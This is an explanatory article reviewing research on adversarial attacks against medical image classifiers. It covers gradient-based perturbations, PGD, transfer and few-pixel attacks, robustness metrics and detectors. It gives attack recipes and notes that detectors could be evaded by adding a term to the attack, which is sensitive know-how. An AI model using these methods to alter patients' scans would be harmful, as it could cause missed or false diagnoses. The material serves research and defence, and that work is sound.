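# How accurate diagnostic AI fails under small changes to the image

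## Diagnostic image models and what counts as a small change

A diagnostic image model is a program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a close-up of a skin lesion, and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Most are deep neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of images already labeled with a diagnosis. The best models match specialists on narrow, well-defined tasks. With many models, though, someone can often reverse a correct diagnosis by changing the image's pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern computed for that purpose. A flip is a reversal like this, in which the patient's true diagnosis stays the same.

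The weakness is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces it to 2004, when researchers got junk mail past simple spam filters by changing a few words. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported it in networks that recognise objects in photographs, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a formula that computes the alteration in a single step. Two papers extended this work to medical images in April 2018. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) attacked models for skin lesions and brain scans in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, which they describe as the first work on adversarial examples in medical imaging. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers for eye, chest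 and skin disease in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*.

### From scan to probability

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. In an 8-bit greyscale image, each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a step of 1 is one grey level. A colour image has three such numbers per pixel. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. They rescaled these numbers to run from −1 to 1 before feeding them to the network.

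The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds a constant, applies a simple nonlinear function and hands the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one raw score, z, for each diagnosis, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

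If the score for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is 2 and the score for "healthy" is 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The model's diagnosis is whichever class has the highest probability. The scores change smoothly as the pixels change, but the diagnosis switches abruptly when a different class gets the highest score. The 0.88 is the output of a formula and doesn't necessarily mean that the model is right 88 times out of 100.

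Medical image models are rarely trained from scratch. Ma et al. and Finlayson et al. both started with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and trained it further on medical images.

### What training asks for

Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss small. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct diagnosis. A model that gives the right answer 0.88 has a loss of about 0.13 on that image, and one that gives it 0.12 has a loss of about 2.1. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The goal is a low average:

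$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct diagnosis, θ is the full set of weights and L is the loss. E is the average over images, in practice the training images.

This expression has no term for images close to x. Two sets of weights can have the same loss on every training image but give completely different outputs for images one grey level away, and the objective does not favour either set. Researchers had mostly assumed that a network would treat near-identical images alike. Szegedy and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly and showed that it fails for deep networks. As Goodfellow and colleagues put it, standard supervised training "does not specify" that the learned function should resist adversarial examples.

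Developers do usually add rotated, shifted or mirrored copies of the training images, and both medical teams did so. That covers a few neighbours of each image out of an astronomical number. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down an objective that covers all of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

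Here δ is a perturbation, any change added to the pixel values, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Each image now contributes its loss under the worst permitted perturbation. Adversarial training approximates this worst case by perturbing the training images at every step to fool the current model, then training on the results with their correct labels.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AUC

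Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack, and it means little unless the type and size of the attack are also given. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a typical pair of these figures. DenseNet121, a neural network, classified 89.3% of 150 images correctly before a gradient-based attack and 62.0% after one at the smallest size tested. The number of correct diagnoses fell from 134 to 93, so the attack made at least 41 of them wrong. At the largest size, accuracy was 34.7%, about what guessing among the three classes would achieve. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval around the 62.0% is wide, from 54.2% to 69.8%.

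Robust accuracy measured with one attack is an upper limit on the model's accuracy under the worst-case perturbation, because a better attack may find more failures. Mądry and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst case. Some papers instead report an attack success rate. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), this is the percentage of images that the model gets wrong after the perturbation. It includes images the model already got wrong, so it differs from the percentage of flips.

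Either kind of accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare. If 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a model that calls everyone healthy is 98% accurate but misses all 20. The AUC (area under the curve) reveals this failure because it measures the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that gives all 1,000 patients the same score has an AUC of 0.5, whatever its accuracy.

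The chest X-ray model that Ma and colleagues trained to find pneumothorax had an accuracy of 93.99% on unaltered images but an AUC of only 0.61. Finlayson and colleagues trained the same kind of network for the same task, on images from the same public collection, and got an accuracy of 94.9% with an AUC of 0.94. Unless the two teams calculated AUC differently, the first model ranked patients little better than chance, while the second ranked them well. An attack that cuts the first model's accuracy from 94% to zero therefore destroys less diagnostic skill than the drop suggests.

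### Measuring the size of a change

Most papers measure a perturbation by its largest change to any single pixel value, called the L∞ norm, and cap that change at a limit written ε (epsilon). The main alternative is the L2 norm, or Euclidean size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel.

The largest change to any one number and the Euclidean size of the whole change can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. In an image of 150,528 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every number by one grey level gives a largest change of about 0.004 and a Euclidean size of about 1.5. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a largest change of 1, which is 255 times greater, but a Euclidean size of only 1.

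Neither measure is the same as visibility. Ma and colleagues prefer the largest-change measure because it fits human perception reasonably well. Mądry and colleagues also use it but call for a more complete measure. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, mention a variant that scales each pixel's change to the pixel's own value, to avoid smudging plain backgrounds. Some medical papers also use a similarity index called SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. Paschali and colleagues' altered images scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

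Epsilon is easy to misread when the pixel scale is unclear. Software may store the same image as numbers from 0 to 255, from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and the same epsilon is a different amount of change on each scale.

| Pixel scale | Size of one grey level | Meaning of ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 0.02 of a grey level |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 5.1 grey levels |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 2.55 grey levels |

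Finlayson and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.02 but did not give the scale of the pixel values, so their perturbations may have been twice as large on one reading as on another. The field's best-known example, an image of a panda that a network relabelled after an invisible change, has an epsilon of 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that this was one grey level on that network's scale, but on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be nearly two grey levels.

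Writing epsilon as a fraction of 255 only partly helps. Ma and colleagues do this and report that strong attacks succeed below 1/255. But their images were scaled from −1 to 1, and if the attack was applied to those rescaled values, 1/255 is half a grey level. An 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so a perturbation that small mostly disappears when the image is saved. It reaches the model only if the attacker can change the pixel values after the software has read the file.

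### Computed changes, noise and ordinary wear

Perturbations of equal size can have very different effects depending on their source. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a particular model give a wrong answer. Random noise is generated without regard to the model. A corruption is a change that ordinary imaging can cause, such as blur, altered brightness, or artifacts from compression or patient movement.

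Papers define "adversarial example" differently. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies the term to any slightly perturbed input that the model gets wrong, which would include errors caused by random noise. The more common definition, used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), requires that someone crafted the perturbation to cause a wrong output. The difference matters for patients. A model that fails under blur or noise can fail in routine use, while one that fails only under crafted perturbations is a security problem, because hospital scanners don't compute the gradients used to craft them.

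Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the model still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

### Computing an adversarial perturbation

The one-step recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method:

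$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The term ∇ₓL is again a gradient of the loss, but the attack uses it to change the image while the weights stay fixed, rather than to change the weights as training does. It gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full allowance in the direction that increases the loss. With an epsilon of one grey level, a pixel at 120 becomes 121 or 119. The program trims any value that leaves the valid range. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network, and the attack works because the effects of many tiny pixel changes add up.

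The method is designed for speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was not meant to find the smallest perturbation that works. The method's weakness is that it relies on the gradient at the original image, but the gradient changes as the image changes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) addresses this by taking many small steps of one grey level each and recomputing the gradient after every step.

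Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard strong attack, starts at a random point within the allowance. It takes a small gradient-sign step and moves any pixel that has changed by more than epsilon back within that limit, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. Ma and colleagues took 20 steps of one-tenth of epsilon each. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though the runs could still have missed a rare, worse perturbation.

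An attacker may try to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). The two are equivalent for a model that chooses only between "disease" and "healthy", because each image has only one possible wrong answer.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Both formulas use the model's own gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. This is a full-access attack, which security researchers call a white-box attack. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, who may be able to submit images and read the answers. Many cases fall in between. Biggio and Roli observe that even an outsider attacking an image classifier knows what task it performs and that its inputs are pixels. An attacker without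 access can use a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on a substitute model and then trying it on the target.

Doctors and journalists mostly use "black box" to mean a model whose reasons nobody can read from its workings. Paschali and colleagues use the phrase in two senses in one short paper, first for the opacity of deep networks and later for attacks computed on other models. Whether people can understand a model is independent of whether an attacker has access to it. A hospital's network may be opaque even to its makers and still be vulnerable to a full-access attack, because the attacker needs the weights to compute a gradient but doesn't need to understand them.

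### Three meanings of "over-optimised"

A common explanation for these failures is that developers have optimised their models too hard. People use this claim to mean at least three different things, so it is hard to test without specifying which one is meant.

An accurate diagnostic model may fail under small changes to the image because it was trained only for average accuracy. Biggio and Roli describe two hypothetical classifiers, of which the more accurate one fails sooner as the attack grows stronger. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that models trained to withstand perturbations of 4/255 lost some standard accuracy, and those trained for 8/255 lost slightly more. Models that could learn only from "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse, still performed well above chance. These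 fragile patterns therefore carry diagnostic information, and training for accuracy alone does not discourage models from using them.

Ma and colleagues attribute much of the fragility of medical models to overparameterisation, meaning that the models have far more adjustable weights than their task seems to need. Networks designed to sort photographs into a thousand categories are now used for yes-or-no decisions about a retina. But in experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a network needed considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, so shrinking a model could make it more fragile.

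The third usage is closest to ordinary overfitting, in which the model has fitted itself to one dataset, with its particular patients and scanners. This is a doubtful explanation of adversarial examples, because Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one network often fooled another trained on entirely different images. That would be odd if each network failed because of quirks in its own training set. But training on a narrow dataset can still make a model less robust on images from elsewhere. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) tested adversarially trained models on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Clean accuracy stayed high, but certified robustness, the share of images for which there is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the model's prediction, was lower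 than on images from the training hospitals.

One of these meanings can apply to a model when the others do not. A small network trained on scans from twenty hospitals is neither overparameterised nor fitted to one dataset, but its training objective may still contain no term for slightly changed versions of those scans.

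## Attacks in the laboratory with full access to the model

Most laboratory tests of diagnostic models strongly favor the attacker. The researchers attack a network they trained themselves, compute a separate perturbation for every test image, and know each correct diagnosis, which the attack formulas require. Under these conditions, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network usually falls to zero or nearly zero. When it doesn't, the attack was often weak.

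### The 2018 experiment

Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers modeled on the best-known successes of medical deep learning. They trained one to detect diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) serious enough to need a specialist from photographs of the retina, one to detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. All the images were public. The team split the retinal images and X-rays by patient, so that nobody appeared in both the training set and the test set. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for each task and didn't adjust the settings further because the first results were already respectable.

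The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 steps and an epsilon of 0.02, which is about 2.5 or 5 grey levels depending on the pixel scale. The table gives the accuracy under each condition, with the AUC in brackets.

| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, full access | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) |
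| PGD, transfer | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Computed patch, full access | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) |
| Computed patch, transfer | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.4% (0.000) |

An AUC of zero is much worse than guessing, because it means every diseased image scored below every healthy one. Only an attacker who knows the correct diagnoses can reverse the ranking completely.

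The full-access PGD attack also made the models more confident in their wrong diagnoses than they had been on unaltered images. Their average confidence rose from between 90% and 96% to 100%. This happens because PGD keeps raising the loss for all 20 steps, even after the diagnosis changes. The loss is highest when the probability of the correct diagnosis is close to zero, so in a model with two classes, the wrong diagnosis gets a probability close to 1. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore have sent none of these.

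For the transfer attack, the team independently trained a second network of the same design, computed the perturbations on it and tested them on the original. They were nearly as damaging on retinal images as perturbations computed on the original itself, but the original still classified 37.9% of the skin images correctly.

The patches are plainly visible, so they fall outside the usual meaning of a small change. The team computed each patch over the whole training set, averaging over positions, rotations and sizes, so that a single pattern would work on any image. As a control, they pasted in patches made from ordinary images that the model scored as most typical of the wrong class. These reduced accuracy far less, so the computed pattern mattered much more than covering part of the picture. Accuracy understates the damage on chest X-rays, where most patients were probably healthy. It stayed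 at 92.1% while the AUC fell to 0.539.

Finlayson and colleagues did not run a similar control for the invisible attack. Testing random noise with the same epsilon would have shown how much of the collapse in accuracy came from the pattern of the change and how much from its size.

### How small the change can be

Ma and colleagues used the same three tasks and the same kind of network, and varied epsilon from 0.2/255 to 5/255. Their test sets held 10,644 retinal images, 8,383 chest X-rays and 533 skin images. They compared the one-step fast gradient sign method with three attacks that take many small steps: the basic iterative method (40 steps), PGD (20 steps) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (20 steps), which optimizes the gap between the network's raw scores instead of the loss.

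At an epsilon of 1/255, the repeated attacks reduced accuracy to at most 0.04% on retinal images, 0% on chest X-rays and 0.43% on skin images. The skin figures correspond to one or two images still classified correctly, out of the 467 that the model had classified correctly before the attacks.

The team also trained chest X-ray models with three and four classes by adding "mass" and "nodule" to "pneumothorax" and "no finding". This table gives the accuracy of each model after each attack.

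| Attack | 2 classes, ε = 0.3/255 | 3 classes, ε = 0.3/255 | 4 classes, ε = 0.3/255 | 2 classes, ε = 1/255 | 3 classes, ε = 1/255 | 4 classes, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% |
| One step | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% | 1.90% | 2.14% | 0.74% |
| Basic iterative | 1.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
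| Carlini-Wagner | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Models with more classes were generally easier to fool, with a few exceptions in the three-class column. This is probably because the attack accepts any wrong answer, so each added class gives it another way to succeed. The added classes were also similar to each other, since radiologists distinguish a nodule from a mass mainly by size. A perturbation of 0.3/255 would mostly disappear in an ordinary 8-bit file, so the results at that size are better evidence about the network's mathematics than about any file an attacker could send.

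The two-class chest X-ray model had little diagnostic skill for an attack to destroy, since its AUC was only 61% despite its 94% accuracy. Ma and colleagues may have computed that AUC from the model's yes-or-no answers instead of its probabilities. If so, it is the average of the share of diseased patients the model caught and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Since most patients were healthy and the accuracy was 94%, the model must then have missed more than 70% of the collapsed lungs. The retinal and skin models are better evidence because their AUCs were higher, at 82% and 79%.

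Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, because they say attacks on photographs often need an epsilon above 8/255. The comparison is weak because the two sets of attacks had different goals and different numbers of classes. The figure for photographs comes from a graph in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* and describes targeted attacks, which had to produce one chosen label out of a thousand. The medical attacks only had to produce any wrong answer, usually from two options.

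### The sharp loss surface

To explain the fragility, Ma and colleagues mapped how the loss changes around individual images. They moved each image by up to 8/255 in each of two directions at once, one computed from the model's own gradients and the other from separately trained substitute models. The loss stayed fairly flat around everyday photographs, but around medical images it rose so steeply that a tiny step was enough to turn a low loss into a high one.

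They give two reasons. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, and maps of the model's sensitivity showed that it sometimes responded to large areas unrelated to the diagnosis. The second, which they consider more important, is that the network is overparameterised. The patterns in its middle layers were much simpler for medical images than for photographs, which suggested to them that a ResNet-50 is far larger than the task requires.

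Ma and colleagues observed the steep surface, but their explanation for it is a guess, because they did not train smaller networks on the same images to see whether the surface became flatter. Their medical and everyday-image models also differed in their images, number of classes and training, any of which could affect the steepness.

### Easy to fool and easy to catch

The same study found that the attacks were easy to detect. Ma and colleagues attacked images that the models had classified correctly, then trained detectors to tell the altered images from the originals. The detectors used the network's internal activity instead of the pixels. The simplest fed the 128 numbers produced by the second-last layer into a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees. Another measured how close an image's internal numbers were to those of training images of the same class,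 on the theory that adversarial images lie in sparsely populated regions.

Both detection methods had an AUC above 98% against all four attacks on all three kinds of image. On everyday photographs, good detectors often scored below 80% against some of the same attacks. A medical detector trained on only one attack also recognised the other three, with an AUC of 100%. Two other detectors did less well, and one scored only 65% against the one-step attack on skin images, where its test set was small (107 originals).

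Ma and colleagues think the attacks are easy to detect because they disturb the network far from the lesion. On a photograph of a cat, the perturbation moved the network's focus from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. On medical images, it moved the focus to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The network's internal activity then looked unlike what a real scan produces.

However, each of these attacks was computed to raise the classifier's loss, with no term in its formula for avoiding the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could add one. Ma and colleagues themselves suggest that attacks concentrated on the diseased area might fool both the classifier and the detector.

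### A small audit with a one-step attack

In May 2026, *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* reported a much smaller fall in accuracy, from 89.3% to 62.0% at an epsilon of 0.021. The network distinguished COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs. It was a DenseNet121, the design behind the well-known chest X-ray model CheXNet.

The study used only 600 X-rays for training and 150 for testing, from a collection of 85,318. The model reached 100% accuracy on its training images by the fifth of ten passes, and the authors acknowledge that it may have overfitted. Results were worst for healthy patients, of whom the model correctly cleared 78% before the attack and 42% after it, when it labeled 24 of the 50 healthy X-rays as non-COVID pneumonia. Its detection of COVID-19 fell from 100% to 72%.

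The study describes accuracy as declining "monotonically" as epsilon grew, but its table shows a rise from 62.0% to 64.0% when epsilon roughly doubled from 0.021 to 0.043. The difference is three images out of 150, well within the margin of error. The per-class figures at 0.021 also imply an overall accuracy of 61.3%, which is the figure the study uses when it tests defences. This differs from 62.0% by only one image, which shows how coarse the measurements are.

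The size of the perturbation is uncertain too. The paper describes 0.021 as 2.1% of the full intensity range, or about 5.5 grey levels. But the images were rescaled before classification by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the software applied the limit to the rescaled values, the real change was a little over one grey level.

Two simple defences did not restore accuracy. Taking a majority vote over five flipped or shifted copies of each image raised it to 72.7%, while blurring the attacked images lowered it to 34.7%. The paper attributes the drop to blurring destroying the fine texture the model relies on. This is plausible, but the paper gives no accuracy for blurred images without an attack, so blurring alone may have caused most of the loss.

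They also argue that scanner calibration and JPEG compression cause changes of similar size, so hospital models may already be receiving images changed enough to cause errors. This doesn't follow from the experiment, which tested only perturbations computed to cause errors, not ordinary changes of the same size.

### Why more steps do more damage than a larger epsilon

On almost any reading of the two pixel scales, the audit used a larger epsilon than Ma and colleagues did, yet its model kept most of its accuracy. This is probably mainly because the attacks differed. The audit's one-step method follows the slope of the loss at the original image, and a big step can overshoot if the slope changes along the way.

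A made-up example with only two pixels shows the problem. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, and let M be the model's margin, the score for the correct diagnosis minus the score for the wrong one. The diagnosis flips when M falls below zero. Suppose that

$$M = 2 - 3a - b + 4ab$$

At the original image, a and b are both zero and M is 2. Raising either pixel slightly lowers the margin, so the one-step attack raises both by epsilon. But the attack never flips this diagnosis, whatever the epsilon, because the last term grows as both pixels rise together and raises the margin. The margin falls to 1 at an epsilon of 0.5 and is back at 2 at an epsilon of 1.

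A repeated attack with an epsilon of only 0.6 takes steps of 0.1 and recomputes the slope each time. The first three steps raise both pixels to 0.3. The slope for b has then reversed, so the attack starts lowering b while still raising a. It ends with a at 0.6 and b at −0.6, which makes the margin −0.64 and flips the diagnosis. The repeated attack succeeds with a smaller epsilon because it can change direction. The example also shows how the damage from a one-step attack can shrink as epsilon grows, although the small reversal in the DenseNet121 audit could equally be due to chance.

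Measurements by Ma and colleagues fit this account. On two-class chest X-rays, PGD with an epsilon of 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 0.56%, while the one-step attack reduced it to 1.90% with an epsilon more than three times as large. On skin images, with both attacks at 1/255, the one-step method reduced accuracy to 30% and PGD reduced it to 0.43%. *A Spatially Distributed Perturbation Strategy with Smoothed Gradient Sign Method* gives the same explanation for the gap, which is that the one-step method assumes a straight slope and a fixed step size. It adds that repeating the step takes more computing time.

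A good score against a one-step attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) tested models that match microscope images of tissue with written descriptions, using only the one-step method. An epsilon of 0.01 barely affected them. Accuracy fell by up to 14% at 0.1 and up to 20% at 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.3 is 76 grey levels, which anyone would notice. These models may be more robust than the classifiers of 2018, but showing this would require a repeated attack.

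### Newer networks

Stronger attacks on recent models have produced results much like those of 2018. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning by the tester. On five collections of medical images, ordinarily trained networks were at most 0.04% accurate under attack at an epsilon of 4/255. Networks with adversarial training were between 57% and 74% accurate, so the collapse can be avoided. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than the images radiologists use.

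Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other, have replaced older designs in many imaging tasks. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) attacked one fine-tuned on retinal photographs. The network summarises each image as a list of 384 numbers, which a final layer turns into a diagnosis. The attack targeted this list rather than the diagnosis. For each test image, the team picked a second image with a different diagnosis, then adjusted the pixels of the first, within a fixed epsilon, until the two images' lists closely matched.

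At an epsilon of 0.02, accuracy at grading diabetic retinopathy fell from 81.3% to about 5%. On a second set of images, where the model only had to separate healthy from diseased eyes, accuracy fell from 87.2% to about 27%. Raising epsilon to 0.10 made almost no difference on either set, so the limit on pixel changes does not explain the remaining correct diagnoses. Shams and colleagues attribute them to errors in the final layer, which sometimes gave two closely matching summaries different diagnoses. An attack aimed directly at the diagnosis would probably have left fewer correct. The altered retinal images closely resembled the originals, with average similarity scores (SSIM) of 0.97 and 0.98.

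Models that answer written questions about a scan are also vulnerable. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that medical vision-language models with ordinary fine-tuning did well on unaltered images, but a PGD attack reduced their overall accuracy to about 25%. Versions fine-tuned on attacked images remained much more accurate under attack.

Some researchers no longer limit how much the pixels can change. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses a text-guided image generator to produce plausible variations of an X-ray that change the model's answer. This makes it harder to tell whether the new answer is wrong. When the model only had to recognise atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), clinicians read 95.9% of the altered images the same way as before. When it had to recognise several diseases, the figure was 73.8%. In the other 26.2%, the alteration may have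 changed what the X-ray shows, so the model's new answer may not have been a mistake.

### Changing only a few pixels

Apart from the patches, the pixel attacks described so far change nearly every pixel slightly. Other attacks change only a few pixels, but by any amount. These attacks don't strictly need full access to the model, because they use only its output probabilities, not its gradients.

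Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, changed one, two or three pixels in images of 224 by 224 pixels. There are about 842 billion ways to change a single pixel in a colour image of this size, too many to try, so they searched with differential evolution. The program starts with 100 random candidates, each a position and a new pixel value. It combines these to make new candidates, compares each new one with an existing one, and keeps whichever fools the model better. It repeats this up to 100 times.

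In two models, the attacks changed the diagnosis from healthy to diseased much more often than from diseased to healthy. Changing one pixel made a two-class pneumonia model label 64% of healthy X-rays as pneumonia, and changing three pixels raised this to 70%. The same attack never made the model label pneumonia as healthy. In a COVID-19 model, changing one pixel caused 21% of healthy patients to be labelled as diseased, but only 4% of pneumonia cases and 1.5% of COVID-19 cases to be labelled as healthy. A chest physician whom the team interviewed said that doctors worry about the change from diseased to healthy, since a false alarm usually leads to more tests that correct it.

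The imbalance may arise because each model tends to give the diagnosis that was most common in its training images. Pneumonia made up 73% of the images in the two-class collection, and the model misclassified about a third of healthy X-rays as pneumonia even before any attack. In the skin collection, one altered pixel changed the diagnosis for 4% of the most common class, ordinary moles, and for 80% of the rarest, a benign growth called dermatofibroma. The retinal scans fit this explanation less well, because one pixel changed the diagnosis for 62% of normal scans even though "normal" was the largest single class.

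Tsai and colleagues also report success rates of 85% to 95% on a chest X-ray model that can list several diseases at once. These rates are not comparable with the others because any change to the list counted as a success, including adding "nodule" to a correct label of "infiltration".

In *Attacking medical images with minimal noise*, Wang, Wildgruber and Wang covered an image of a diseased patient with random noise until a ResNet-50 classified it as healthy. They then removed the noise from more and more pixels, keeping each reduction only if the model still misclassified the image. An average of 30 altered pixels remained on chest X-rays, 18 on skin images and 11 on retinal images. Each image has 50,176 pixels, so even 30 is only 0.06% of the total.

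In this experiment, the initial noise made the model classify every diseased X-ray and retinal image as healthy, but it worked much less well on images of healthy patients. Tsai and colleagues found the reverse for pneumonia. Whether few-pixel changes produce false alarms or missed disease seems to depend on the model and its training data.

Few-pixel attacks are less dependable than attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment on lung CT scans in which a one-step gradient attack lowered accuracy by 36%, while a one-pixel attack lowered it by only 2% to 3%.

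### Existence and frequency

Tsai and colleagues suggest that one-pixel errors could arise without an attacker, from a faulty instrument or a processing mistake. Such errors happen, but their experiment gives little evidence of how often one would change a diagnosis. The search could try up to about 10,000 candidate changes for each image and needed only a small fraction of them to work, whereas a faulty detector element damages whichever pixel it sits behind.

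The full-access experiments give strong evidence that, for an ordinarily trained network, almost every correctly classified image lies within a few grey levels of one that the network gets wrong. The finding holds across several diseases, kinds of image and network designs. However, none of them shows how common these misclassified images are, because a gradient attack searches for them directly and succeeds whether a tenth of the permitted perturbations would change the diagnosis or only one in a trillion.

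*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* turns the question of frequency into a separate measure. For an image x with the correct diagnosis y, it is the probability that the model f still answers correctly after a random perturbation δ no larger than a limit γ:

$$R(x, \gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big], \quad \|\delta\| \le \gamma$$

If one permitted perturbation in a billion causes an error, R is 0.999999999, but the image still counts as a failure in a worst-case test. A model with a robust accuracy of zero could therefore make such errors often or almost never in routine use, because R depends on which perturbations are likely. Full-access attacks don't measure that likelihood. It has to be estimated from the noise, blur and compression that real equipment produces.

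## Attacks without access to the model

An attacker without access to a diagnostic model's weights can still try a transfer attack, which uses a perturbation computed on a substitute network. Transfer attacks generally do less damage than full-access attacks, and the difference depends on what the two networks have in common.

### Why a perturbation transfers

Two networks trained for the same task tend to be sensitive to some of the same pixel changes, and they don't need to agree closely for an attack to transfer. Take a simplified pair of models in which each of n pixel values has the same influence, w, on the diagnosis, and only the direction of that influence can differ. A one-step attack moves every value by ε in the direction that hurts the substitute. If the target shares that direction for a fraction q of the values, the remaining changes help the target instead, and its margin falls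 by

$$\Delta M = \varepsilon w n q - \varepsilon w n (1-q) = \varepsilon w n\,(2q-1)$$

With 60% agreement, the attack is one-fifth as strong on the target as on the substitute, so it needs an epsilon five times larger to match a full-access attack. Random noise with the original epsilon agrees with the target on about half the values, so its effects mostly cancel, and it typically changes the margin by only εw√n. For an image of 150,528 numbers, the transferred attack at that same epsilon is still about 78 times as strong as the noise.

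Real networks are not this uniform, but sharing a design, starting weights or similar training images makes their sensitivities more alike. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier measurements of decision boundaries, the places where a network's answer switches. On average, the boundaries of two networks lay closer to each other than to the images. A perturbation that moves an image across one boundary will therefore often move it across the other.

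### Pre-training, design and training data

Bortsova and colleagues measured how much each of these factors matters. They trained networks to find diabetic retinopathy in 88,702 eye photographs, to label 14 conditions on 112,120 chest X-rays, and to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes in 327,680 small microscope images. The networks used one of two designs, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121, and started from either random weights or weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs.

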